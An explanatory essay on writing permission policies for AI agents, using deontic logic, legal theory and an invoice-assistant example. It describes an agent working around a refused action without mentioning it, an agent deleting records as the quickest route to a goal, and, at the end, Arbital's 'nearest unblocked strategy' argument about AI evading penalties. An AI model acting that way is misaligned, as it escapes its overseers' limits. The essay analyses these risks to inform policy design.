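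They also leave open how often someone may use a choice. "You may eat an apple or a pear" permits either fruit, but not necessarily both. As with the payments to suppliers 3 and 4, a company that turns "pay invoice 12 by card or by transfer" into two "allow" rules needs another rule to stop the assistant from paying it twice.

Some linguists reject line 3 and leave the logic as it was. They hold that "you may pay by card or by transfer" literally means P*a* ∨ P*b*, and that listeners infer from how people talk that both methods are allowed, since a shopkeeper who took only cards would have said so. Negation favours this view, because "you may not pay by card or by transfer" bans both methods, which is the denial of P*a* ∨ P*b*. If the original sentence literally meant P*a* ∧ P*b*, its denial would leave open that one method was acceptable.

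This seems a plausible account of conversation, but a policy engine can't use it. The inference depends on a speaker who knows the rules and is trying to be helpful, and the engine has only a formula, so the policy writer has to write a permission for each option.

### Some way of doing it, or every way

The logics described so far attach permission to statements, such as "the customer pays by card". In *Permissions and Obligations*, McCarty (1983) proposed attaching permission to descriptions of actions instead. This helps with goals, because one description can cover many ways of acting.

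Van der Meyden (1990), in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, argued that applications such as legal information systems need at least two notions of permission, one for free choice and one for the lack of a prohibition. Pucella and Weissman, in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies*, explain how his logic separates them. A system moves between states by transitions, and the policy marks each transition as permitted (green) or forbidden (red). An execution of an action is a sequence of transitions, and it is green only if every step is green. Complex actions are built from simpler ones: α;β means doing α and then β, α ∪ β means doing either, and α\* means repeating α any number of times. The two kinds of permission are:

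- Perm(α)φ: at least one green execution of α leads to a state where φ is true.
- FreePerm(α)φ: every execution of α that leads to a state where φ is true is green.

In Pucella and Weissman's example, Alice wants a file that she can download from the network or copy from a disk, and the policy permits only copying. Perm is true of "download or copy" because she can get the file by copying, which is permitted, but FreePerm is false because she could also get it by downloading, which is not.

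In *Multi-level permission*, Csirmaz connects this distinction to free choice. If someone may mail a letter, then under Perm they may "mail it or destroy it", because one of the options is acceptable. Perm therefore obeys line 2 of the derivation but not line 3. Under FreePerm they may do so only if mailing and destroying are both permitted, so line 3 holds and line 2 fails. The explosion occurs only if a single notion of permission obeys both lines.

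Suppose the company tells the invoice assistant to "reconcile the accounts", which means making the records agree. Supplier 4 has billed slightly more than the company has paid. The assistant can go through the invoices by supplier, by date or by amount. It can then settle the difference in four ways: pay the rest in band 1, get a corrected invoice from the supplier, get a credit note, or delete the record that doesn't match. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 ways to reconcile the accounts. The company prohibits deletions, so only 9 of them are acceptable.

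Perm is true of this goal because it requires only one of the 12 ways to be acceptable, while FreePerm is false because it requires all 12 to be. If an assistant knew only that Perm was true and picked a way to reconcile the accounts at random, it would delete a record one time in four. A real agent doesn't pick at random, but deleting a record may well be the quickest way to finish.

FreePerm has a weakness too, because it is automatically true if no execution reaches the goal. If the assistant has no way to reconcile the accounts, then every way of reconciling them counts as acceptable, so someone testing a policy should also check that at least one way exists.

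Pucella and Weissman think many computer applications do not need the distinction, and their examples use only Perm. That is reasonable when the question is whether a reader may enter a library, but less convincing when an agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself.

A yes-or-no verdict on each step may also be too coarse. Csirmaz assigns each step a level of confidence and gives a sequence the lowest level among its steps or, if some levels can't be compared, their greatest lower bound. One can then check whether at least one way of acting reaches a given level, or whether every way does. For example, the company might rate paying the difference lower than asking the supplier for a corrected invoice, without prohibiting either.

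*Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (2014) calls an action weakly permitted if it is allowed in some scenarios and strongly permitted if it is allowed in all of them. In this use, neither term implies that anyone granted the permission.

### When the outcome depends on someone else

The assistant can only ask the supplier for a corrected invoice, and the supplier may not reply. Shi deals with this by distinguishing actions that *ensure* an outcome, whatever anyone else does, from actions that *admit of* it, or leave it possible.

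In Shi's example, a large factory shares a river with a smaller one upstream, which may dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day. The fish die if the daily total exceeds 100 grams. They are certain to survive if the large factory dumps no more than 40 grams. Above that, survival is still possible up to 100 grams, but it depends on the smaller factory. If the large factory dumps 60 grams, for example, the fish survive only if the smaller one dumps no more than 40. A regulation that lets the large factory dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed" could therefore mean a limit of either 40 or 100 grams.

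Combining this distinction with "some" and "every" gives four forms of permission:

- **WA**: some permitted action admits of the outcome.
- **WE**: some permitted action ensures the outcome.
- **SE**: every action that ensures the outcome is permitted.
- **SA**: every action that admits of the outcome is permitted.

The regulation can be read as either an SE or an SA permission. The WA and WE forms are more natural when a separate obligation restricts the factory. If a contract requires the factory to dump at least 30 grams, it can still choose a permitted amount that ensures the fish survive, such as 35 grams. If the contract requires at least 50 grams, no permitted amount ensures their survival, though some still admit of it.

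The assistant's four ways of settling the difference with supplier 4 look like this:

| Action | Permitted | Ensures that the records agree | Admits of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the rest in band 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ask for a corrected invoice | yes | no | yes |
| Ask for a credit note | yes | no | yes |
| Delete the record | no | yes | yes |

WA and WE are true here, and SE and SA are false because of the last row. If the company stopped permitting the payment, WE would also become false. The assistant could still pursue the goal by permitted means, but only the prohibited method would guarantee it.

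Shi proves that none of the four forms can be defined from the other three, even using "not" and "or". The proof for WA uses a system with two agents and three states, *s*, *t* and *u*, and a statement *p* that is true only in *u*. It relies on four sets of states: the empty set, {*u*}, {*s*, *t*} and the set of all three. The complement of any of these sets is also one of the four, and so is the union of any two. If the states where a statement is true form one of these sets, the same holds for the statement produced by applying WE, SE or SA to it for either agent, which makes 24 cases to check. So the states where a formula without WA is true always form one of the four sets. The formula "agent *a* has a permitted action that admits of *p*" is true in exactly *s* and *u*, and {*s*, *u*} isn't one of the four, so no formula without WA is equivalent to it. The other three proofs use the same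 method with different systems.

The result holds only if there is some uncertainty about an action's outcome, due to another agent or chance. With a single agent and fully predictable actions, an action ensures an outcome exactly when it admits it, so WA is equivalent to WE and SA to SE. Even then, "some" and "every" can't be defined in terms of each other.

The proof shows that one kind of prohibition cannot express SE, not that prohibitions can never replace permissions. This kind comes from negating WA, and it prohibits an outcome by saying that the agent has no permitted action that leaves the outcome possible. A policy made up only of statements such as "do nothing that could cause a record to be deleted" cannot state that every sure method of reconciling the accounts is acceptable.

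The proof does not show that a list of prohibited *actions* would be insufficient. Each of Shi's models specifies the permitted actions in each state, and any other available action is prohibited. Someone who knows which actions are prohibited and what each action can lead to can work out whether each of the four forms holds. Shi's translations of the four forms into two existing logics of agency support this, because their only normative term is a constant meaning "the agent's action is permitted". SE, for example, becomes the claim that no prohibited action ensures the outcome.

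The proof also does not show anything about explicit permission. Every action in these models is either permitted or not, so they represent an action that somebody approved the same way as one that nobody thought about.

### Writing the permission

A policy engine allows or refuses individual requests, but an assistant pursues a goal such as "reconcile the accounts" through a series of them, including reads, emails, payments and perhaps deletions. Whoever writes the policy therefore has to decide whether permission for the goal includes permission for any of these steps.

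One option is to grant the goal together with the acceptable means:

> The assistant may reconcile the accounts by reading invoices 1–20, emailing suppliers 1–10 and paying suppliers 1–8 in bands 1–2.

This covers the nine acceptable ways and none of the three that delete a record. The author could instead permit "any way of reconciling the accounts that does not delete a record", which has the same effect on the 12 known ways. But if the assistant finds a thirteenth, such as changing an amount with a tool that the company installs next year, only the second wording permits it.

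The other option is to state that the means are not included:

> The assistant's task is to reconcile the accounts. This sentence does not permit any tool call. Other rules decide each request.

This suits a company that already has an allow-list, and it matches how Pucella and Weissman treat new grants. In their logic, granting a move from one kind of state to another permits only single transitions, not every sequence that starts and ends in the right place. In their example, a rule that lets Alice go from school to home allows her to bike or take a cab, but not to go to the docks first, persuade strangers to buy her beer and then stagger home.

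Without one of these statements, the agent or the engine has to guess the means that the goal implies. Inferring them from a user's words is a separate problem.

If other people can affect the outcome, the author should also specify whether the agent must ensure that outcome or only leave it possible. Suppose the assistant may pay suppliers "as long as the account is not overdrawn", the account holds 1,000 euros, and colleagues can spend up to 600 of it the same day. If the assistant must ensure that the account is not overdrawn, it can pay out up to 400. If it only has to leave that possible, it can pay out the full 1,000, because colleagues might spend nothing. A company that wants the guarantee should write the 400 euro limit into the rule.

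## Testing whether prohibitions could replace the permissions

Prohibitions can replace permissions without loss only if the set of possible requests is fixed, every request gets either yes or no, and nothing about the policy matters except those answers. Policies for real agents seldom meet all three conditions.

### When the two lists are equivalent

The invoice assistant's allow-list and deny-list gave the same answers because each of the 100 requests was on exactly one of them. Similarly, for any fixed set of requests *R*, an allow-list that permits the set *A* is equivalent to the deny-list that prohibits every other request in *R* (the set *R* \ *A*). Any other deny-list would refuse a request in *A* or allow one outside it, so each allow-list has exactly one equivalent deny-list, and vice versa.

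This argument depends on all three conditions. Both lists must apply to the same *R*, each request must fall into one of only two groups, and two policies must count as equivalent whenever their answers agree.

*Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) similarly treats whatever is not negatively permitted as a system of prohibitions, in a wide family of logics. Logicians can study this system with the same kind of rules as any other set of norms. This works because a negative permission is by definition only the absence of a conflicting obligation.

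Equivalent lists can differ greatly in length. Suppose a company allows an unusually large payment if both members of any one of three pairs have signed it: Ana and Ben, Carla and Dev, or Eva and Farid. In a policy language where a line applies only if all its conditions hold, the allow-list has 3 lines. The deny-list must cover every case in which each pair is missing at least one signature. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to pick one missing person from each pair, so it needs 8 lines, such as "refuse if Ana, Carla and Eva have not signed". No line is redundant, because if those three are the only people who haven't signed, no other line applies. Ten pairs would need 10 lines in the allow-list and 1,024 in the deny-list. The deny-list can also be the simpler one, since a policy that permits everything except one action is much easier to write as a prohibition.

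Sometimes the actions to prohibit can't all be listed. The invoice assistant had only 20 possible email addresses, but a real email tool can send to any address, so no finite list of individual addresses can prohibit everything except the ten suppliers. The author would have to write "Refuse: email any address except 1–10", which is a prohibition that contains the whole list of permitted addresses.

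### When a new tool arrives

Suppose the company installs a fifth tool, which lets the assistant change the bank details of any of the 10 suppliers. There are now 110 possible requests. The allow-list still permits 46 of them, but the deny-list still prohibits only 54, so it now permits 110 − 54 = 56. The ten extra requests are the changes of bank details, which nobody has decided to permit and which a fraudster could exploit.

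If a set *N* of new requests is added to *R*, the allow-list still permits only *A*, but the old deny-list permits *A* ∪ *N*. To make the two lists equivalent again, the company has to add every request in *N* to the deny-list, which in this case would grow to 64 requests.

The set of possible requests can grow without a new tool. If the company takes on an eleventh supplier with a new email address, the assistant gains six possible requests, one email and five payments. The original deny-list limits how much the assistant may pay suppliers 1 to 8 and 9 to 10, but has no line about supplier 11. The assistant may therefore pay the new supplier in band 5, the largest, although it may pay established suppliers only in bands 1 and 2. The equivalence can also fail without a new request if a list loses a line when one agent passes it to another.

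A better-written prohibition would avoid the problem with the new tool. "The assistant must do nothing except the following 46 things" covers requests that don't exist yet, and it permits the same requests as the allow-list however many tools the company adds. It works because it doesn't try to name the prohibited requests in advance. But it lists the 46 permissions as exceptions, so the company still has to write and maintain them.

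### When the policy is silent

The original allow-list treats all 54 unlisted requests alike, although the company may have thought about only some of them. Suppose it permitted the 46 listed requests, deliberately prohibited the 10 deletions, and never considered the remaining 44, which are the emails to addresses 11–20 and the other 34 payments. Requests now have three statuses, but a list of prohibitions can record only two, because a request is either on it or not. The 44 would be indistinguishable from the deletions the company decided against if it put them on the list, and from the invoices it decided the assistant may read if it left them off.

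Any method of turning policies into lists of prohibitions must give some different policies the same list, because there are more policies than lists. Each request can be permitted, prohibited or unmentioned, so *n* requests allow 3ⁿ policies. A list of prohibitions is a subset of the requests, so there are only 2ⁿ lists. Two requests allow nine policies and four lists, and 100 requests allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ policies and 1.3 × 10³⁰ lists. With 100 requests, the obvious method of keeping the prohibitions and dropping the permissions turns 2⁹⁰ different policies into the same list of 10 prohibited deletions, because each of the other 90 requests could be either permitted or unmentioned.

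The lost distinction affects the engine's behaviour if the engine can do something besides allow or refuse a request. The runtime Agentao can refer a request to a person, so the company could have its engine allow the 46, refuse the deletions and ask a person about the 44. A list of only the 10 prohibitions doesn't show which of the other 90 requests to ask about.

Some legal theorists deny that actions the rules don't mention have a status of their own. Woleński (1982), in *Deontic sentences, possible worlds and norms*, considers an authority that lays down a finite and consistent set of obligations. These obligations logically divide all possible actions into the obligatory, the forbidden and the indifferent. The indifferent actions are those left over, so the authority doesn't need to list them or even think of them.

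The Argentine legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin (2013) argues in *Algunas respuestas a los críticos* ("Some replies to the critics") that this kind of argument proves too little. "Everything is green or not green" is true, but it doesn't imply that everything has a colour. Likewise, it may be true that every action is either prohibited or not, but it doesn't follow that the norms regulate every action. Ku Yanasupo (2020), in *La importancia del concepto de permisión en los sistemas normativos*, similarly accepts that one may interpret an unprohibited act as permitted, but not that the legal system has therefore regulated it.

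The difference is easy to see in personal commands. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive*, a paper about moral obligation and permissibility, says the usual definitions of each in terms of the other clearly don't hold for such commands. If nobody has ever told a child not to smoke, that doesn't give the child permission to smoke.

Treating silence as permission can also produce results that no lawmaker would have chosen. Navarro, in *Normas permisivas y clausura de los sistemas normativos*, gives an example from the Argentine Civil Code that Bulygin and his co-author Carlos Alchourrón had analysed. On their account, the code requires someone who has acquired land to return it to its true owner if they paid nothing for it, or if they bought it honestly from a dishonest seller. The rules don't mention a dishonest buyer who paid a dishonest seller. If whatever the rules don't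 mention is permitted, the dishonest buyer may keep the land while the honest one must return it. Argentine lawyers avoid this result by reasoning that if the honest buyer must return the land, the dishonest one must do so all the more. That reasoning is available only if the code's silence is a gap, and there would be no gap if the legislature had expressly permitted dishonest buyers to keep the land.

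### When someone changes the policy later

Two companies use the same assistant, and both companies' engines allow it to email supplier 9. The first company has a rule that grants this, while the second has no rule about it and uses default permit. A new administrator at each company then adds the line "The assistant must not email suppliers". This contradicts the existing rule at the first company, so somebody has to decide which prevails. The second company has no rule for the new line to contradict, so the emails stop without anyone having to notice that they were allowed before.

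Alchourrón and Bulygin described this effect in 1981 using two sets. Kristan (2014) explains and defends their account in *V bran izraznemu pojmovanju pravil* ("In defence of the expressive conception of rules"). Let *C* contain everything an authority has commanded, and let Cn(*C*) add whatever follows from those commands. An act *p* is prohibited if ¬*p* is in Cn(*C*). The second set, *Z*, contains everything the authority has refused to make obligatory. If *p* is smoking and a ruler called Rex announces, "I hereby permit you to smoke," he adds ¬*p* to *Z*, because he has refused to make not smoking obligatory.

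If smoking was not prohibited before Rex's announcement, Cn(*C*) stays the same, and his subjects may do the same things as the day before. But if someone later commands them not to smoke, ¬*p* will be in both Cn(*C*) and *Z*, and the code will need a priority rule to settle the conflict. Without the announcement, ¬*p* would have been added to the commands without conflict.

Rex might also permit his subjects not to smoke, which puts *p* into *Z* next to ¬*p*. Kristan reports an objection by Cristina Redondo and Pablo Navarro that Rex would then have to withdraw all his commands, because everything follows from a contradiction and the consequences of *Z* would therefore include every proposition. Kristan answers that nobody needs the consequences of *Z*. Rex has to withdraw only the commands that imply a member of *Z*, and a command to pay taxes implies neither smoking nor not smoking. This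 seems right, and it matters for a policy because a company that permits its assistant to email supplier 9 usually also permits it not to.

Kristan also describes a second version, in which Rex performs a distinct act of permitting and *p* goes into a set of permissions. The two versions differ on what Rex has done, but both require a second set beside the commands, and a deny-list has no such set.

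*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) gives the same effect as a reason to keep explicit permissions even for acts that nothing prohibits. They can prevent future prohibitions from holding, either in general or in particular contexts. Dynamic permission extends this protection to some acts that no rule grants. How much protection a permission gives depends on how the policy settles conflicts. If prohibitions always win, the emails will stop at both companies. A program that compares old rules with new ones can still warn the administrator first at the first company, but not at the second, where it would have no old rule to compare with the new one.

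The last line of the deny-list, "Allow everything else", can't give the same protection to everything at once, as Navarro explains. Suppose a constitution permits whatever the law doesn't prohibit, and each permission that follows from this clause has constitutional rank. Parliament could then never prohibit anything new, because the constitution would already permit it. Lawyers don't read such clauses that way, and an administrator should likewise read "Allow everything else" as permitting an action only until someone writes a rule against it.

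### Who can break a permission

An assistant that never pays supplier 4 has not violated its permission to pay that supplier. A permission doesn't restrict its holder's conduct, so, as Navarro notes, the holder can't disobey it. If the company complains about unpaid bills, it is relying on a separate rule that requires the assistant to pay them.

Other parties can violate the assistant's permission, as the engine does if it refuses the assistant's request to pay supplier 4 in band 2. Default permit also requires the engine to allow that payment, so this case alone doesn't count against the deny-list. The two lists differ for people whose conduct the default doesn't govern, such as a colleague who deletes supplier 4's bank details because she dislikes the supplier. Ku Yanasupo argues that a permissive norm can oblige others to make the permitted act possible, or at least forbid them to interfere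 with it. The absence of a prohibition on the assistant puts no such duty on anyone.

Judges are the standard example of people who apply rules addressed to others. According to Alchourrón and Bulygin, a judge must dismiss the claim if a norm permits what the defendant did, but if the law is silent, the judge must decide the case and has no duty to decide it in a particular way. Juan Carlos Bayón thinks this must rest on a misunderstanding, because if no norm gives the claimant a right to stop the defendant, the claimant has no such right. The judge must then dismiss the claim whether a norm permits the act or the law is silent.

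Navarro has two answers to Bayón. The first comes from an Argentine divorce in which the couple's son was the wife's lawyer. The husband objected, and no rule covered the situation. The court borrowed a rule about witnesses in criminal trials and removed the son from the case. Another court could have let him stay because nothing prohibited it, so the judges evidently had a choice. The second answer is that a duty to dismiss such claims has to come from a norm addressed to judges. Many legal systems may have one, but a legislature could repeal it, so the duty doesn't follow from the law's silence alone.

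A manager who receives the requests an engine can't decide is in much the same position. If the company has permitted the payment, the manager has no reason to delay it. If the policy doesn't mention the payment, the manager has to use judgement, unless the company has also written a rule for managers.

*Varieties of permission and judicial discretion* reports that the law professor Juan Ruiz Manero has proposed replacing the distinction between strong and weak permissions with one between protected and unprotected permissions. Only a protected permission obliges others to tolerate the act. The proposal is useful because the term "explicit permission" can blur this difference. A company may permit its assistant to do something without forbidding anyone to interfere.

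### The dispute over permissive norms

Legal theorists have argued for decades about whether permissions are norms. In 1968 Ross denied that they are, as did Kazimierz Opałek and Jan Woleński in 1973. Alchourrón and Bulygin defended permissive norms against Ross. In *Sin permiso* ("Without permission"), Monti (2013) sides with Ross and reconstructs the strongest version of his argument.

A code that consisted only of permissions would guide nobody. If nothing is forbidden, a rule that people may hunt makes no difference to what they should do. Obligation is therefore the basic notion, and "hunting is permitted" means only that no norm in the code forbids hunting. Lawmakers do achieve things by enacting such sentences, but Monti finds three uses for them in Ross, and none requires a permissive norm:

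- **Exception.** A legislature bans hunting in a district and adds that people may hunt there on public holidays. For Ross there is one norm here, a ban on hunting on other days. The second sentence clarifies the first.
- **Repeal.** A legislature that once banned hunting enacts that hunting is permitted. This takes the ban out of the code and puts nothing in its place.
- **Limit on power.** A constitution guarantees a freedom. The legislature's power does not extend to prohibiting what the constitution guarantees.

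These are not equally good substitutes for a permission if the policy may change. Suppose the company's rule is "no emails except to suppliers", and an administrator adds "no emails to suppliers". The two rules are consistent and together ban all email, because an exception limits only the rule it belongs to. A repeal is no better, since it leaves no rule on the matter, and someone can reintroduce the ban the next day without contradicting anything. Only the limit on power guards against a later ban, as Rex's announcement did.

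Opałek and Woleński reached Ross's conclusion with a different argument, which Zirk-Sadowski (2020) sets out in *The Normative Permission and Legal Utterances*. They first accept, for the sake of argument, their opponents' four separate categories: obligatory, explicitly permitted, forbidden and indifferent. They then ask which category the omission of an explicitly permitted act belongs to.

1. If the omission were obligatory, the act would be forbidden.
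2. If the omission were forbidden, the act would be obligatory, and it would count as permitted only for that reason.
3. If the omission were indifferent, the act would be indifferent too.
4. So the omission must also be explicitly permitted.

In the narrow sense, explicit permission always covers both doing something and not doing it, so it is a counterpart of indifference. In a broad sense that includes obligatory acts, it is a counterpart of weak permission. Opałek and Woleński conclude that permissive norms are not a separate kind of norm.

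The four steps show that a granted permission has the same form as indifference, but the two can still differ. In the town that Calegari and colleagues imagined, residents may keep a cat or not, and no rule stops them from keeping a bobcat or not. Only the freedom to keep a cat or not comes from a decision about that animal, and nothing in the four steps captures this difference.

Alchourrón and Bulygin had three replies to Ross, and Monti finds that all of them fail.

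The first reply is that explicit permission makes a practical difference in a hierarchy. If a king permits something, his minister can't prohibit it, though the minister could have if the king had merely not mentioned it. Monti agrees but says that this supports Ross, because a norm that restricts what a minister can enact is a rule about the minister's powers and doesn't guide the conduct of the person who holds the permission. Such limits also matter when there is only one authority, so they don't depend on hierarchy.

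The second reply is that Ross confuses analysis with elimination. Physicists can analyse tables in terms of atoms, but tables still exist. Monti answers that the question is whether legal theory needs the concept of a permissive norm, not whether such norms exist in the way tables do. If exceptions, repeals and limits on power can do everything the concept is used for, legal theory doesn't need it.

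In their third reply, Alchourrón and Bulygin argue that Ross contradicts himself. He says that permissions cancel prohibitions, but they argue that one prohibition can't cancel another, so permissions can't be reducible to prohibitions. Monti accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, because cancelling a norm takes an act of repeal, which need not be a norm of conduct.

Bulygin answered Monti in the same issue of the journal. Ross had held that the negation of a norm is an empty sentence. Bulygin finds this very strange, because "You don't have to close the window" is as much a prescription as "Close the window". He also argues that if "I permit smoking" were empty, negating it would turn an empty sentence into a prohibition. Bulygin denies that obligation comes first, since von Wright built his logic from permission and used it to define obligation. The fact that each can be defined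 in terms of the other undermines the claim that obligation is basic in the logic, but Ross's practical point still holds, because a code that only grants permissions forbids nothing.

Bulygin is not sure about the practical point either, since parents might guide their children entirely by permissions, such as "I permit you to go to bed at ten", in the hope that the children will use them. This argument is less convincing, because a child who goes to bed at ten has probably understood the permission as a request, and one who stays up until midnight hasn't disobeyed.

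His last remark is the most useful for someone writing a policy. If permissions repeal prohibitions and limit powers, as Ross admits, then it matters little whether we call them norms or acts of repeal, because they help to regulate conduct either way. Monti accepts that authorities use permissions for these purposes, and much of the remaining dispute is about the definition of "norm". His criticisms of the three replies seem sound, but they show only that legal theory can describe permissions under other names. They don't show that a list of prohibitions addressed to the permission's holder would have the same effect, and Monti doesn't claim this.

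Navarro defends permissive norms with an argument about completeness, which he takes from Alchourrón and Bulygin. Suppose lawmakers want one final rule to cover every act that the code doesn't mention. "Whatever is not mentioned is prohibited" contradicts itself whenever the code mentions neither an act nor its omission, because it prohibits both. "Whatever is not mentioned is obligatory" contradicts itself in the same case, because it requires both. Only permission can apply consistently to both an act and its omission, so only a permissive rule can complete the code.

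The argument works for codes that govern omissions as well as acts, but not for a policy engine. The engine only approves or refuses requests, so it doesn't govern omissions. It can refuse every unlisted request without requiring the assistant both to pay supplier 9 and to refrain from paying.

### Turning permissions into prohibitions on other people

Since a limit on power is the one substitute that survives later changes, an opponent of permissions should start there. Instead of removing a permission, the opponent can turn it into prohibitions on everyone except its holder. "The assistant may pay supplier 4 in band 2" would become:

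- Administrators must not prohibit this payment.
- The engine must not refuse a request for it.
- Colleagues must not obstruct it.

This is much stronger than the deny-list. The assistant can't violate these rules, because none is addressed to it. An engine violates one if it refuses the payment, as does a colleague who deletes the bank details. An administrator's ban on payments to supplier 4 conflicts with an existing rule. A new tool causes no trouble either, as long as the engine also has a general instruction to refuse whatever these rules don't protect.

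The translation even escapes the counting argument, which assumed that every prohibition on the list was addressed to the assistant. If the list may also contain prohibitions on administrators, there are two yes-or-no choices for each request:

| The assistant must not do it | Administrators must not prohibit it | Status of the request |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | unmentioned |
| yes | no | prohibited |
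| no | yes | permitted |
| yes | yes | contradictory |

For *n* requests this gives 4ⁿ lists. Leaving out those with a contradictory request gives 3ⁿ, exactly the number of policies.

Prohibitions can replace the permissions if they can apply to anyone, not only the assistant. But the opponent has had to concede that no set of prohibitions on the assistant alone was enough, and that the new rules still have to identify each permitted request. The company's 46 permissions become 3 × 46 = 138 prohibitions, or three long ones that each contain the original list.

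"Must not obstruct" also leaves many ways of obstructing unstated. Opałek and Woleński accepted that lawmakers can't do without permissions in practice. According to Zirk-Sadowski, their example was ownership. To protect an owner by commands and prohibitions alone, a legislature would have to anticipate every possible way of violating the owner's rights. That is technically impossible, so it gives the owner a right to use the property instead. Opałek and Woleński still held that the norms behind such a law are only commands and prohibitions. Zirk-Sadowski objects that nobody has proved the versions with and without permissions equivalent in use, so for now their equivalence is only assumed.

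An administrator might also break the first rule and prohibit the payment. If the rule imposes a duty, the administrator has done wrong, but the new prohibition is in force and the engine will block the payment. If the rule limits the administrator's power, the new prohibition is void and the engine should ignore it. Ross had the second kind of rule in mind. Von Wright had suggested that a strong permission might be a promise not to interfere, and Ross replied that a constitutional limit isn't a promise that the legislature will refrain from using a power, because the legislature was never given that power. A prohibition on administrators captures only the duty. To limit their power as well, the company has to build its software to reject any edit that would ban the payment.

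The translation can also give the assistant too much protection. The company may want it to email supplier 9 for now, but still let the finance manager stop the emails at any time without having to overcome an earlier rule. This permission is explicit but unprotected. To translate it, the company would have to drop the prohibition on administrators, and the request would then fall into the same row of the table as one nobody has considered. The company could record its approval in a log or in a comment beside the rules, but that record would be a list of permissions.

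## Choosing what happens to actions no rule mentions

Most policies leave some requests unmentioned, and the default determines whether those are allowed. If the company's rules mention only the 46 requests it permits and the 10 deletions it prohibits, the engine allows 46 requests under default deny and 90 under default permit. The default therefore determines the outcome of 44 requests, almost half of those the assistant can make.

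### The two closure rules

Legal theorists call a rule that settles every unmentioned case a closure rule. There are two:

- Whatever is not prohibited is permitted.
- Whatever is not permitted is prohibited.

The closure rules "whatever is not prohibited is permitted" (¬F*a* → P*a*) and "whatever is not permitted is prohibited" (¬P*a* → F*a*) are equivalent under the textbook definition of permission, P*a* = ¬F*a*. Each is the contrapositive of the other, and both are true by definition. They differ only if "not prohibited" means that no rule prohibits the act and "not permitted" means that no rule explicitly permits it. The first closure rule is then default permit and the second is default deny.

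The law uses both defaults. Private persons may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so a woman who wants a purple front door doesn't need a statute that allows one. Public bodies generally need legal authority for what they do, at least when they interfere with people's rights, so the council can't fine her for the door unless a law gives it that power. The details differ between countries, but the usual justification is that private persons may pursue their own purposes, while officials hold their powers for purposes set by law.

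An agent uses its principal's money and accounts, which makes it more like the council than the householder. The comparison isn't conclusive, because employees also act for someone else and few employers list everything an employee may do. But employers can count on restraints that Shajari argued an agent may lack.

### Which mistakes come to light

Computer security has a more specific argument for default deny. Saltzer and Schroeder made it in 1975 under the name "fail-safe defaults", crediting E. Glaser, who had suggested the principle ten years earlier. They argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to refuse a legitimate request, which people soon notice, but a mistake in one that excludes access tends to allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Massacci reproduces the passage in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for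 building security*.

Suppose whoever writes the invoice assistant's allow-list forgets supplier 7. The engine refuses the next payment to supplier 7, the supplier complains, and someone adds the missing line. If whoever writes the deny-list forgets supplier 10, the assistant can pay a supplier it has no reason to pay. Everything works as before until a fraudster sends a convincing invoice in supplier 10's name.

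Saltzer and Schroeder give two further reasons for denying access by default, in a longer quotation on the Shostack + Friends Blog. In a large system, nobody will have thought properly about every object, so it is safer if the neglected ones are inaccessible. They also thought a cautious designer should have to justify granting access, and that looking for reasons to refuse it was the wrong frame of mind.

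The word "tends" in the first argument is important, because the result depends on the kind of mistake:

| Mistake | In an allow-list | In a deny-list |
|---|---|---|
| The author leaves out a line | Refuses a wanted request | Allows an unwanted request |
| The author writes a line too broadly | Allows an unwanted request | Refuses a wanted request |

An allow-list that mistakenly permits payments to suppliers 1–10 instead of 1–8 fails without warning, as does a deny-list with a gap. The argument for default deny therefore depends on authors forgetting things more often than they grant too much. That is plausible for a careful author, but less so for one who is tired of complaints about refusals and grants access to a whole tool at once.

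The argument also holds only if somebody sees the refusals. An employee who can't open a file will ask for access, but an agent may look for another way to finish the task and never mention the obstacle. A company that relies on refused actions to reveal its mistakes should therefore log the refusals and have someone read the log.

Massacci questions a third assumption, that refusing is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about systems whose purpose was to let people use information. Someone whose request fails in such a system keeps the access they already had, so they are no worse off. Refusal can do harm when software controls physical things. In Lappeenranta, Finland, an attack on a heating system's internet connection made the system restart endlessly, and the only remedy was to disconnect it by hand. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had refused manual access.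 His gravest example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried and failed to take back control from anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor data.

Refusing an invoice assistant's request to cancel a mistaken payment could be worse than allowing it. Massacci notes that organisations are told in a US government catalogue of security measures to choose whether a system should fail open or fail closed, but are given no guidance on how to choose. A sensible first step is to work out, for each tool, what state a refusal would leave things in. If that state is dangerous, whoever writes the rules should explicitly permit the action that would end it, such as cancelling or stopping, and can then keep default deny for everything else.

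### The nearest unblocked strategy

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument covers gaps that an author leaves by accident and that someone may later find by chance. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have argued that a capable system will find such gaps because it searches for ways to reach its goal.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, sets out the argument as a series of rounds. In each round, a system chooses the best option it can find under its current preferences, and its programmers dislike the result. They add a penalty for that option, which changes the system's preferences and improves its behaviour. Later the system becomes capable enough to consider more options, and the best one under its new preferences closely resembles the penalised option but falls just outside the penalty.

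In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to administer heroin. When they penalise that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it considers inventing a new one. Further penalties lead it to plan a machine that administers heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the banned behaviour probably scored highly on the system's goal, so similar behaviour is likely to score almost as highly.

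The argument depends on three conditions:

1. The system searches for whatever achieves its goal, so that blocking one option sends it to the next.
2. The domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the similar options. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because one can check every square on the board.
3. The system has no complete measure of what people value. A chess program can evade no one's intentions about winning, because the rules define a win exactly.

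Arbital cites no experiment. The closest it comes to evidence is the observation that when a new law bans a profitable practice, the people and firms that used it often switch to one that barely complies.

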